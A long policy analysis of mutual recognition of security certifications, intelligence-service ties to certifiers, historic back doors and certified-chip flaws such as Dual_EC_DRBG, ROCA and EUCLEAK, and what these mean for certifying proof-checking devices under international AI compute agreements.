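In June, China asked the EU at the World Trade Organization to delete or substantially amend the provisions on "countries of cybersecurity concern" and "non-technical risks", according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. At the end of July, a spokesperson for China's trade promotion council called for performance-based, technology-neutral rules, according to Liu's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026).

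This is essentially the argument for certification, which judges a product by its own properties. It is less persuasive because China requires its own government offices to buy processors that have passed a domestic "secure and reliable" assessment.

The heads of 17 European telecoms operators also opposed the plan, though over its cost. They warned that removing high-risk equipment could use up the money needed for 5G and 6G networks and disrupt services. In October, another Chinese state newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, featured their statement prominently in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026).

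On 30 November Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported that the member states had dropped the idea of designating countries. Kitson cites Politico's reporting that they feared economic retaliation from China. The EU would keep the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment, and Huawei would still face restrictions. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the change and suggested that the EU would lose influence by not naming its adversaries.

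If the revision becomes law in this form, a European government could cite it as legal grounds for refusing a certificate for a banned company's product, but it would still need a case against that particular company. Under the January proposal, a new Chinese manufacturer of proof-checking devices could have been excluded because of its home country alone. The current version therefore allows more recognition, although member states seem to have agreed to it because they feared China, not because they had come to trust Chinese products.

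### Do the exceptions save recognition or hollow it out?

Supporters of the exceptions can argue that the agreements would not exist without them. Many of the agencies that sign the agreements also protect their governments' secrets, and they would be unlikely to join if they then had to install whatever a foreign laboratory had passed. The limit to "that application only" also stops a member from using its secrets as an excuse to close its whole market. For example, a company that supplies banks keeps the benefit of its certificate even if the army rejects the same product.

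American practice gives this argument some support. The NSA adds conditions to foreign evaluations but does not discard them. It also has its own reasons to maintain recognition. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems*, a brochure for agencies and manufacturers, notes that certified commercial products typically cost less than government-developed ones and are available sooner.

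Critics can reply that the exceptions remove the buyers whose trust would mean the most. Military and intelligence agencies face the most capable attackers and have the best evaluators. If they won't rely on a foreign certificate, a bank might wonder why it should. The exception for conflicts with the law is also open-ended, since each member writes its own laws. Members can use either exception without telling anyone.

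The supporters have the better case for ordinary products. Most firewalls and smartcards protect unclassified data, so the exceptions don't affect most of the market, and states have kept joining the Arrangement. The case is weaker for AI, because a few very large data centres could matter more than thousands of small ones, and a government could place some of the large ones under military control. An agreement that covered 95% of AI chips could therefore still leave out the most important data centres.

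### Which exception would cover a proof-checking device

In a commercial data centre, the exception for conflicts with the law would matter most. Governments that require proof-checking devices will do so by law, and may add a domestic test, a list of approved algorithms or a ban on certain suppliers. Any of these could give them a legal reason to refuse a foreign certificate. In a military laboratory, the exception for classified information would usually be enough to justify refusal, because the AI models and their training data would be secret.

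Both exceptions deal with a state deciding what to install in its own systems, so neither really fits an agreement between rivals. The United States would not learn what was running in a Chinese military laboratory by refusing to recognise a Chinese certificate.

States would therefore need a new clause. The easiest to negotiate would exempt military sites altogether. But a company could then train a forbidden model in a military data centre with its government's help, and other states could not get in because the site would be classified.

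A better clause would let a state add to the common requirements but not remove any. The "CNSA-only" mode works roughly like this, since the product keeps its foreign evaluation and also meets an American condition. An army could put its own proof checker beside the agreed one, or surround the device with extra protection against leaks, as long as the agreed checker could still stop a forbidden program. A state that wanted to depart from the common requirements would have to announce it, and the other states could then ask for an inspection.

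Armed forces would probably resist even this, because a device that can block a forbidden program can also fail during a war. The first agreement might therefore have to exclude military sites. States could still limit how many AI chips may move to those sites, and count them using the chip register that Aarne and Petrie propose.

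## Whether a state can trust a foreign evaluator tied to an intelligence service

Members of the worldwide Arrangement must recognise each other's certificates, even those issued by a foreign intelligence service, unless an exception applies. The best-known case is the NSA, which runs the American certification scheme and also intercepts foreign communications. Such an agency gains from weak equipment abroad, so foreign buyers have reason to ask whether it would report every weakness it found.

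### Who signed in 2014

When the Arrangement's members replaced its text in 2014, 17 of them issued certificates. By a rough count, intelligence services represented six of the 17:

| Body behind the scheme | Countries issuing certificates in 2014 |
|---|---|
| An intelligence service, or an office inside one | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Spain, United Kingdom, United States |
| A company or institute with ties to an intelligence service | Netherlands, South Korea |
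| A separate security agency | France, Germany, Norway |
| A ministry, standards institute or other public body | India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, Sweden, Turkey |

Intelligence services backed five of the 16 certification schemes: those of Britain, Canada, Spain and the United States, and one shared by Australia and New Zealand. All six countries except Spain belong to the Five Eyes, an alliance that shares intercepted communications. Britain and New Zealand have since stopped issuing certificates.

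Some of the other bodies also have current or past ties to intelligence services. A unit of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD supervises the company that runs the Dutch scheme. Germany's BSI now answers to the interior ministry, but it grew out of the cipher office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service.

China and Russia, which are outside the Arrangement, also tie evaluation to their intelligence services. Russia's FSB certifies encryption itself, and Western researchers have linked China's main evaluation centre to the Ministry of State Security.

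### The case for letting these agencies certify

An agency that breaks codes knows what a chip has to withstand. Few other public bodies employ people with this skill, and a civilian office would probably have to recruit from the same small group. Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, said in a statement published by Tech Monitor, a trade news site, that the agency applies decades of experience both to "breaking codes for foreign intelligence" and to making codes for American national security systems.

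These agencies also have to protect their own governments. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025), a presentation by the head of the American scheme, says the scheme oversees evaluations to make commercial products available for national security systems. It counts more than 250 products in over 1,000 configurations. If the NSA certified a weak product, it could expose American secrets.

Accredited private laboratories do the testing, not the NSA, as the NSA explained in the Arrangement's early days. An agency that wanted to pass a sabotaged product would have to deceive the laboratory's engineers or involve them. Keeping quiet about a flaw the engineers had missed would be easier and much harder to prove.

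The history of DES, the encryption standard the United States adopted in 1977, supports both sides. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher's internal tables but also tried to persuade the company to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Outside researchers later discovered that the tables resisted a kind of attack nobody had published in the 1970s. But the short key made it easier for an organisation with enough computers to try every key.

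Self-interest gives an agency a reason not to leave a flaw in equipment its own government uses if any skilled attacker could exploit it. But if only the holder of a secret number can use the flaw, the agency could leave it in place and still feel safe.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA designed Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which cryptographic modules make their keys. ISO, the international standards organisation, adopted it in November 2005, before NIST did, according to *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* by Ashur and Luykx, cryptographers who worked at KU Leuven in Belgium.

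The standard specified two points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator starts each round with a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the first coordinate of *s* × *Q* and uses the first coordinate of *s* × *P* as its next secret number.

Anyone who knows only the two points cannot feasibly work out how they are related. But whoever chose them could have picked a number *d* first and arranged that *P* = *d* × *Q*. That person could then predict the generator:

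1. Take one output. It leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so try all 65,536 possibilities to recover the point *s* × *Q*.
2. Multiply this point by *d*. The result is *d* × *s* × *Q* = *s* × *P*.
3. Read off the first coordinate, which is the generator's next secret number, and calculate every later output from it.

A little more output shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, showed publicly in 2007 that this was possible. They did not claim that anyone had kept such a number, and nobody has since shown publicly that the NSA did. But the standard didn't explain where the points came from.

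The generator was one of four that NIST had approved, and a module had to use an approved generator to be validated under FIPS 140. The laboratories checked that a module's outputs matched the standard, so a module that reproduced the suspected back door exactly would pass, even if everyone in the laboratory was honest and competent.

Validation also gave companies a reason to use the generator. Art Coviello, who led the security company RSA, said that making it the default had allowed the company to meet government requirements, according to SecurityWeek. Threatpost reported that the generator was central to a secret $10 million contract between RSA and the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

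The suspicion became much stronger in September 2013, when documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested deliberate sabotage. According to the Benton Institute's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, the documents stated that the NSA "became the sole editor" of NIST's publication. In a bulletin that month, NIST (2013) urged users to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment.

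Withdrawal took longer:

- In April 2014 NIST removed the generator from the draft of its revised standard. It cited its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence.
- NIST advised buyers to ask vendors whether their modules relied on it and, if so, to have them reconfigured. It also pointed to a list of the modules that contained it.
- NIST's programme for testing algorithms stopped testing the generator during 2014, according to NIST (2015).
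- Formal approval ended with the final standard in June 2015, as NIST notes on its historical validation list. NIST had said it did not intend to allow a transition period after that.

The generator therefore remained approved for almost eight years after the public demonstration of how a back door could work.

A later case showed that the owner of a back door may not be its only user. In December 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls, which used the same generator with a different *Q*. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another. The rest of the mechanism was already in place, so this change alone allowed anyone who knew the matching secret number to decrypt traffic that the firewalls protected.

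A proof checker could contain a similar flaw and accept any file carrying a mark that only one agency could produce. The argument from self-interest is even weaker for proof-checking devices than for encryption. A government that wanted to break an AI agreement would want such a flaw in the devices in its own data centres, so that it could run forbidden programs while the devices reported compliance. Its evaluators, who have a duty to serve their own government, would then have a reason to hide the flaw.

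### Why ISO rejected Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power. It later proposed them for an ISO standard. Experts debated the proposal for three and a half years before rejecting it in April 2018.

*How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (Ashur and Luykx, 2018) attributes the rejection of the ciphers to the NSA's constant refusal to explain its design decisions and choice of parameters, rather than to a known back door. After strong opposition, the agency released a paper in 2017 that it presented as an explanation, but Ashur and Luykx thought many questions remained open.

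The NSA was disappointed. Ziring said the ciphers were good and had solid security. He said NSA analysts had examined them for several years and academics around the world had studied them since 2014. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier doubted that they contained back doors (Schneier 2018, *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*).

If Schneier is right, everyone lost two useful ciphers because the NSA would not explain them. But it is hard to blame the experts, since ISO had already adopted Dual_EC_DRBG. The opponents also included experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, which are all friendly to the United States and belong to the Arrangement. These countries could recognise NSA certificates for ordinary products and still refuse to adopt an NSA design that the agency would not explain.

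### A Swiss company with hidden owners

Many governments bought their cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed that the CIA and the BND had secretly bought the company in 1970. American and German specialists arranged for many of the machines to use ciphers that they could break, and both services read the messages of governments that used them.

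More than 120 countries bought from the company, including Iran, India, Pakistan, and several Latin American countries under military governments. The Soviet Union and China did not buy its machines. The BND sold its share to the CIA in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

Most of the company's staff did not know who owned it. In the late 1970s Mengia Caflisch, one of the engineers who did not know, designed a cipher that the NSA feared it couldn't break. Managers stopped production after 50 machines and sold those to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

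Customers sometimes became suspicious, as Argentina did after its 1982 war with Britain. The company sent an expert, who blamed an outdated speech scrambler and assured the Argentinians that the main machine was unbreakable. The Argentinians had no evaluators who could show that the expert was wrong, and they kept buying from the company.

The Crypto AG affair is relevant mainly to the search for a neutral authority. It is not direct evidence about any certification body, because the company made equipment and did not certify it. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that it exported weak machines. States that wanted a neutral laboratory for proof-checking devices would have to examine its owners, funding and senior staff as well as its home country.

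### Nvidia's H20 and American location checks

China raised similar suspicions about an AI chip in July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator mentioned calls in the US Congress for advanced chips to carry location tracking, and said that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

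Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden off-switch would help hackers and hostile states.

An outsider has no good way to settle such a dispute. Nvidia cannot prove that something is absent from a chip with billions of transistors, and the Chinese regulator might have commercial reasons for its accusation, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips. An American certificate would not have helped, because China suspected the American government.

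Eight members of Congress had indeed introduced a bill two months earlier, the Chip Security Act, that would make companies build location checks into AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China.

By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who needed to approve this, had done so the day before. Congress still had to pass the package. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects President Trump to sign almost anything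 in the package because he wants the defence spending.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The mechanism need not be inside the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic inspections at the customer's site are one of several options, but objects that an operator could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit. The most intrusive option is for the chip itself to respond to a signal in a way that reveals roughly where it is.

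Industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits.

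Checking a chip's location is different from being able to switch it off. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, an earlier draft of the bill avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process. The distinction may not reassure a Chinese buyer much. If a chip can take instructions from American software to report its location, the buyer has to trust that the software will never instruct it to do anything else.

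Proof-checking devices would make this worry more serious, because they are designed to block programs. Evaluators would have to establish that nobody can trigger a block except under the agreed rule, and no state would want to rely only on the other side's intelligence service for that assurance.

### How many authorities should have to approve

If any single authority might be mistaken or dishonest, states could require several to approve each design. A simple calculation illustrates the benefits and drawbacks, using hypothetical numbers rather than estimates of how real authorities perform.

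Let *f* be the probability that an authority passes a sabotaged device, and *b* the probability that it blocks a sound one. Suppose *f* is 1% and *b* is 5% for every authority, and their mistakes are independent.

| Approval rule | A sabotaged device passes | A sound device is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One authority decides | *f* = 1% | *b* = 5% |
| Any one of 18 is enough | 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>18</sup> = 16.5% | *b*<sup>18</sup>, practically zero |
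| All of three must approve | *f*<sup>3</sup> = 0.0001% | 1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>3</sup> = 14.3% |
| Two of three must approve | 3*f*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *f*) + *f*<sup>3</sup> = 0.03% | 3*b*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *b*) + *b*<sup>3</sup> = 0.7% |

Recognition works like the rule in the second row, with the Arrangement's 18 authorising participants as the authorities. The 16.5% figure holds only if the manufacturer of a sabotaged device applies to all 18. In practice, the manufacturer would choose the weakest or friendliest one.

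Requiring two of three evaluators to agree works better than relying on a single authority, because the other two can outvote one who is too lenient or too strict.

An intelligence service that wants a particular result is a different problem from an occasional mistake. Suppose that one authority always passes the sabotaged device, or always blocks the sound one, while the others behave as before:

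| Approval rule | A sabotaged device passes, if one authority always passes it | A sound device is blocked, if one authority always blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| The dishonest authority decides alone | 100% | 100% |
| Any one of 18 is enough | 100% | Practically zero |
| All of three must approve | *f*<sup>2</sup> = 0.01% | 100% |
| Two of three must approve | 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>2</sup> = 2% | 1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>2</sup> = 9.8% |

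Under mutual recognition, one dishonest authority can get a sabotaged device into every member state. Requiring all three authorities to approve gives the best protection against sabotage but lets any of them stop the whole project. If two of the three must approve, no authority can pass a sabotaged device or stop the project on its own.

A two-of-three rule would be difficult for the United States and China because of the third seat. If its holder always sided with one country, the other's vote would never matter. Each would probably prefer a rule that requires both to approve. If both authorities were honest, a sabotaged device would then have a 0.01% chance of passing, and a sound one would have a 9.8% chance of being blocked. If one were dishonest, the other would still catch the sabotage 99% of the time.

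### When the authorities make the same mistake

All these figures depend on independence, which real authorities often lack. They may share:

- **A laboratory.** Some companies run laboratories in several countries, and an authority may reuse results from an earlier evaluation. If two authorities read the same laboratory's report, they will both miss what it missed.
- **A standard.** Dual_EC_DRBG was in the ISO standard as well as the American one. Any number of authorities could have tested a module against either and passed it.
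- **Political pressure.** The United States lobbied its allies to exclude Huawei from their networks, and it could lobby them over a proof-checking device too. The Five Eyes countries also have intelligence ties that might discourage one from exposing another's operation.

Even a small chance of a shared failure makes a large difference. Suppose each authority still passes a sabotaged device 1% of the time, but there is a 0.5% chance of a common cause that makes all of them pass it. The chance that all three pass it is then about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times higher than the 0.0001% for independent failures. The chance that at least two of the three pass it is also about 0.5%. Adding more authorities barely helps, since the common cause would mislead them too.

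The differences between the authorities therefore matter more than their number. An American and a Chinese authority with separate laboratories and different tools would probably give better protection than authorities from ten close allies that all read the same report. Rivalry helps because each has a strong reason to look for what the other might have hidden. But it also makes wrongful blocking more likely, since a suspicious evaluator can nearly always find something to object to.

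### Civilian control, peer assessment and open designs

One remedy would be to take certification away from intelligence services. This is worth doing where a country has enough civilian experts, but it is not sufficient. NIST was already a civilian agency when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, and it relied on the NSA for expertise. In 2014 an advisory committee told NIST that it could ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it. If a civilian certifier cannot do this, the intelligence service still makes the decisions, and they look more independent than they are.

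Peer assessment, in which experts from other states examine an authority's work, can expose poor skills and careless procedures. It is less useful against deliberate deception, because assessors normally see only a few cases, and an agency that wanted to pass one sabotaged device could handle all the others perfectly. Many assessors would also come from agencies with ties to intelligence services, so they would have the skill to recognise deception but may have little wish to expose an ally.

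Assessors could do more by repeating some of the work. For a proof-checking device, they could choose a certified design themselves and attack it in their own laboratory, without telling the original authority which one. This would catch some false results, although a back door like the suspected one in Dual_EC_DRBG could go undetected however many times they did this.

Open designs deal with that problem better. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness because the standard was public, whereas Crypto AG's customers could not study its ciphers in the same way. But publication helps only if someone acts on what outsiders find, and NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard for six years after the warning. States would need to agree in advance that a credible public finding suspends approval until the authorities have answered it.

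Designers must also publish the reasons for their choices along with the design. Simon and Speck were fully public, and the experts still could not tell why the NSA had chosen their parameters. Cryptographers often avoid this doubt by deriving constants from something nobody could have rigged, such as the digits of pi. A proof checker needs few arbitrary numbers, so its designers could explain each one.

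Rivals would still need joint inspection, because an open design does not show that the finished chip matches it. But open designs would let states reject a device solely because another state refused to explain part of it, as the ISO experts did with Simon and Speck, without having to show that the part was a back door.

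## Whether certificates catch the flaws that matter, and who can withdraw them

Honest and skilled evaluators also miss flaws. In 2017 and 2024, outside researchers reported serious weaknesses in Infineon security chips that had passed demanding Common Criteria evaluations. Both weaknesses had existed for years, and many other certified products contained the chips.

### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

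To create an RSA key pair, a device picks two large prime numbers and keeps them secret. Infineon's cryptographic library picked primes with a recognisable structure. This flaw, known as ROCA, let an attacker calculate the private key from the public key without access to the device.

Researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, the company Enigma Bridge and Ca' Foscari University of Venice found the ROCA flaw. They told Infineon about it on 1 February 2017, according to Qualys, a security company. The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012, according to the Masaryk group's page, CRoCS's *ROCA*. Some of these devices had FIPS 140-2 validation. RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) gives the Common Criteria levels as 5 with additions for the smartcard chip and 4 with additions for the TPM, the security chip in many computers.

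Estonia's identity card had a French certificate from 2013. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, reconstructed why the warning did not alert Estonia. On 20 June 2017 all EU members received an incident report from an Austrian e-health provider. The report named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. More than a hundred certificates refer to the chips in those two products, but the Estonian card's certificate does not, because the card used a different chip with the same library.

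The Estonian government learned of the problem in early September, seven months after Infineon did and shortly before local elections with online voting. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) cites a news report that put the number of Estonian cards at 750,000. On 3 November Estonia blocked the affected cards and began issuing new digital certificates for them. Officials knew of no identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

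Estonia could act because it controlled the digital certificates on the cards, which are files that link a key to a person. These are unrelated to the French security certificate, so every card would have kept working if France had withdrawn it.

BSI kept certifying one of the affected chips, the M7892 B11, and issued the fifth certificate for it in 2020. The library versions those certificates covered contained another serious flaw, which nobody reported until 2024.

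### EUCLEAK

In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small security company, described a weakness in how Infineon's library makes digital signatures with ECDSA, a widely used method. Each signature needs a fresh secret number. The time the chip takes over one step depends on that number, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions reveal the timing. Someone with expensive equipment, the right skills and a few minutes with the device can record enough to work out its private key later.

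The library had a countermeasure, but it was too weak. Roche estimates that the flaw existed for more than 14 years and went through about 80 evaluations, all at the two highest grades of vulnerability analysis. BSI issued all but two of the certificates on Roche's list, and the Dutch scheme issued the other two.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Roche starts to study the library on a smartcard with a similar chip |
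| Summer 2023 | Roche gives up, then resumes early the next year |
| 5 April 2024 | The attack works on a YubiKey, a widely used login key |
| 19 April | Roche tells the manufacturers, BSI and the French agency ANSSI |
| 6 May | YubiKey's maker, Yubico, replaces Infineon's library with its own in new keys; owners cannot update old ones |
| 26 July | Infineon tells Roche that it has a working patch |
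| 3 September | Roche publishes |
| 2 October | BSI certifies a TPM with new software |

Infineon offered Roche a patched TPM to examine. Roche declined because the repair would be hard to judge without the source code, and left the check to the licensed laboratory, which can read the code. The repair therefore went through the same kind of evaluation that had missed the flaw.

BSI certified three TPMs with patched software and said that German identity cards were not vulnerable, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI was still analysing other products and expected manufacturers to inform their customers. The entry for one of the new certificates, BSI (2024), mentions only "optimizations and bugfixes", so a buyer could not tell from it that the previous version had a serious flaw. In November the consultancy Secorvo (2024) reported that most manufacturers whose products might be affected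 had not said whether they were.

Roche (2025) noted in *EUCLEAK*, a March conference talk, that Infineon had made no public statement. Roche knew of new library versions for three of the four chip families, but none for the oldest. Usually, nobody can update the library on a chip already in use.

### Payment terminals that were "evaluated"

In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge examined two card terminals that were common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Visa had approved both. The researchers showed that a person with basic skills and cheap improvised tools could tap a line inside the terminal and record card details and PINs. Most of the individual protections worked as intended, but they did not cover that line.

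The payment industry had described such terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria. Britain's certification body, then part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that it had never certified them. A laboratory had examined the terminals, but no certification body had reviewed its work, so there was no certificate to withdraw. The evaluation report also remained secret from the people who relied on it, according to *SoK*, a former evaluator's study of Common Criteria failures (Patel, 2026). Evaluation is easily confused with certification, and even Patel calls the device "certified".

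Patel blames such misses partly on how laboratories look for weaknesses. In American evaluations, they search public sources for known vulnerabilities, then test whether these apply to the product, assuming an attacker of basic ability. They have no set procedure for finding unknown flaws, so the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the laboratory. Patel admits having less first-hand experience of this part of the work than of the rest. ROCA and EUCLEAK show that deeper evaluations can also miss flaws, since the laboratories in those cases had to assume much more capable attackers.

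### Known flaws across thousands of certificates

The group at Masaryk University built a tool, sec-certs, to study how often certified products turn out to be flawed, since a few famous cases do not show this. The tool collects the public documents for every Common Criteria certificate and matches the products with the US National Vulnerability Database.

Janovsky and colleagues found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (7%). About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public on the day of certification. Some of these products may have included a patch, but the certification documents often do not mention patches. The most common weaknesses, led by buffer overflows, were much the same as in open-source software.

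They also tested whether products with higher assurance levels have fewer flaws, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Assurance level had a correlation of −0.02 with the number of vulnerabilities, which is practically zero. Its correlation with their average severity was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have less serious flaws. The grade of vulnerability analysis correlated similarly, at −0.08 with number and −0.34 with severity.

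These figures have several limits:

- The severity results leave out smartcards, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. The tool found only two distinct vulnerabilities for all certified smartcards, ROCA and one in a chip used in Google's Titan login key.
- The tool could match only 13% of certificates to a product in the database. In a sample of those, 89% of the matches were correct.
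- The tool counts a flaw in any part of a product, including parts that the laboratory did not evaluate.
- A correlation does not show that the evaluation prevented anything. Manufacturers that pay for a high level may simply be more careful, and researchers may study their products less.

The database can undercount, as its EUCLEAK entry shows. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), a copy of the entry, names two Yubico product lines and adds only that other uses of an Infineon library "may also be affected". A count based on product names would miss most of the certified chips on Roche's list.

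The results are therefore least informative about the hardware most like a proof-checking device. For ordinary products, they modestly support the idea that deeper evaluation is associated with less severe flaws.

### Flaws that spread with reused parts

*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) traces how certified products depend on each other. About 62% of certified smartcards reuse another certified product or its components. In November 2023, 23% of all valid smartcard certificates depended on just ten products, all of them chips. The most widely used was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw. 77 other certified products relied on that chip directly or indirectly.

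Reusing parts saves money, and a widely used part can justify a very thorough evaluation. Certificates that name their components also make it easier to find the products a new flaw affects. But one mistake in a shared part can reach dozens of products. The researchers examined 15 groups of products by hand, and 69% of the references they checked were to a part that the newer product used as a whole. In those cases, a critical flaw in the part would probably have spread to the newer product.

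A combination of sound parts can also be unsafe. The Athena IDProtect smartcard contained a cryptographic toolbox with a secure set of functions and a fast set, and only the secure set had protection against this kind of leak. The researchers who broke the card in 2019 thought its developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. Both the card and the toolbox had French certificates. A proof checker added to a certified chip would carry the same risk, so the laboratory would have to examine how the checker uses the chip.

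### Do separate national evaluations find more?

Public cases give little support to governments that insist on their own tests in the hope of catching what a foreign laboratory missed. Some devices with the ROCA flaw had passed both Common Criteria evaluation and FIPS 140-2 validation. So had Athena IDProtect and an STMicroelectronics TPM, and researchers found timing leaks in both. The German and Dutch schemes both certified chips with the EUCLEAK flaw.

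Repeated evaluations seem to share blind spots. If 80 independent evaluations each had a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that all would miss it would be 0.9<sup>80</sup>, or about 0.02%. Either each evaluation of Infineon's library had far less than a 10% chance of finding EUCLEAK, or the evaluations were not independent. Both explanations are plausible. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations, and laboratories in Europe use shared attack methods.

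But this evidence is one-sided, because only flaws that every evaluator missed become public scandals. If a Korean laboratory finds a weakness that a German one missed, the manufacturer can fix it without outsiders ever hearing of it. FIPS validation and Common Criteria evaluation also test for partly different things, so a chip that passes both has been tested more broadly than a chip that passes only one.

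National authorities differ in strictness. Germany and the Netherlands require a new assessment of the oldest certified part in a layered product every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that 1% of Dutch certificates relied on parts older than that, compared with 19% of French and 23% of German ones, though some reassessments may be unpublished. France has since become stricter, and its share fell to 4% for certificates issued from 2020 on.

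The claim is therefore unproven in general, and wrong if the second evaluation only repeats the first. Roche found EUCLEAK by working on one library in short bursts over two years, without the source code that laboratories have. States that want a second evaluation to add something should probably give it to people with different methods and no tight deadline, not just to a laboratory in another country.

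### What withdrawal does

The body that issued a certificate decides whether to withdraw it. Other members of the worldwide Arrangement can stop recognising the certificate if negotiation fails, but they cannot cancel it. In Europe, a certificate can lose the Arrangement's mark but stay valid.

Certification bodies rarely seem to end certificates early because of a known flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, and only two of those products had a vulnerability in the database. They could not tell why the other certificates had ended because certification bodies do not publish their reasons. They recommend that the bodies start doing so.

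Most certificates expire after five years and go into the Arrangement's archive. An archived certificate is no evidence of a flaw, and the product keeps working. Janovsky and colleagues found that after a part's certificate is archived, other products' active certificates continue to depend on that part for more than a year on average. They also found four certificates that had been archived together after somebody discovered a vulnerability. Evaluators then reused the earlier evaluation results to issue new certificates quickly.

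Installing a security patch can end a product's certified status sooner than the flaw it fixes, because the operator no longer runs the certified version. An operator who waits keeps a known weakness. Certification bodies can extend a certificate to an updated version if the changes are minor, but attackers may exploit the flaw before that happens. Janovsky and colleagues describe one such update that came three years after certification and fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the original certificate was issued. In several other updates, vulnerabilities were dismissed as outside the evaluated part of the product, and the reasoning was left in an unpublished report.

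Buyers can set their own deadlines for replacing products. When the NSA takes a product off its list of those approved for protecting classified data, customers may not register new systems that use it and must replace it within two years, according to the NSA's *Archived Components List*. The NSA also considers whether a vendor has been willing to fix vulnerabilities, and requires the vendor to promise to fix them in future.

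### NIAP's rules from 2025

NIAP, the American certification body, changed its rules in May 2025, while auditors were examining how it had certified two Ivanti products with known flaws. Before then, any security-relevant vulnerability could keep a product off its list. According to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, mainly "crucial" ones now do. A vulnerability is crucial if all of these apply:

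- it is in a component that the evaluated product uses;
- an attacker can exploit it remotely;
- it affects cryptography, leaks keys or passwords, gets around access controls, or lets the attacker run code.

The laboratory must search for vulnerabilities no more than 30 days before NIAP lists the product. If the manufacturer cannot fix a crucial one in time, the laboratory submits a plan with deadlines. NIAP can still require a fix for any other vulnerability. It also removes products that manufacturers no longer support. By September 2025 it had published a notice headed "Product Removals due to CVEs" (known vulnerabilities), according to a newsletter from the certification consultancy Corsec (2025).

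The new rules address the Ivanti problem, since a search in the last month would pick up most newly published flaws. They do less about physical attacks. EUCLEAK, for example, would not count as crucial because the attacker has to hold the device. atsec thinks NIAP concentrates on remote attacks because most protection profiles assume that users and administrators are trustworthy.

### Flaws that AI finds

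The clearest evidence from 2026 is the short spike Breitner described in discoveries of proof-checker flaws. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for certified chips. Patel's October 2026 study discusses AI only as something that laboratories may have to certify.

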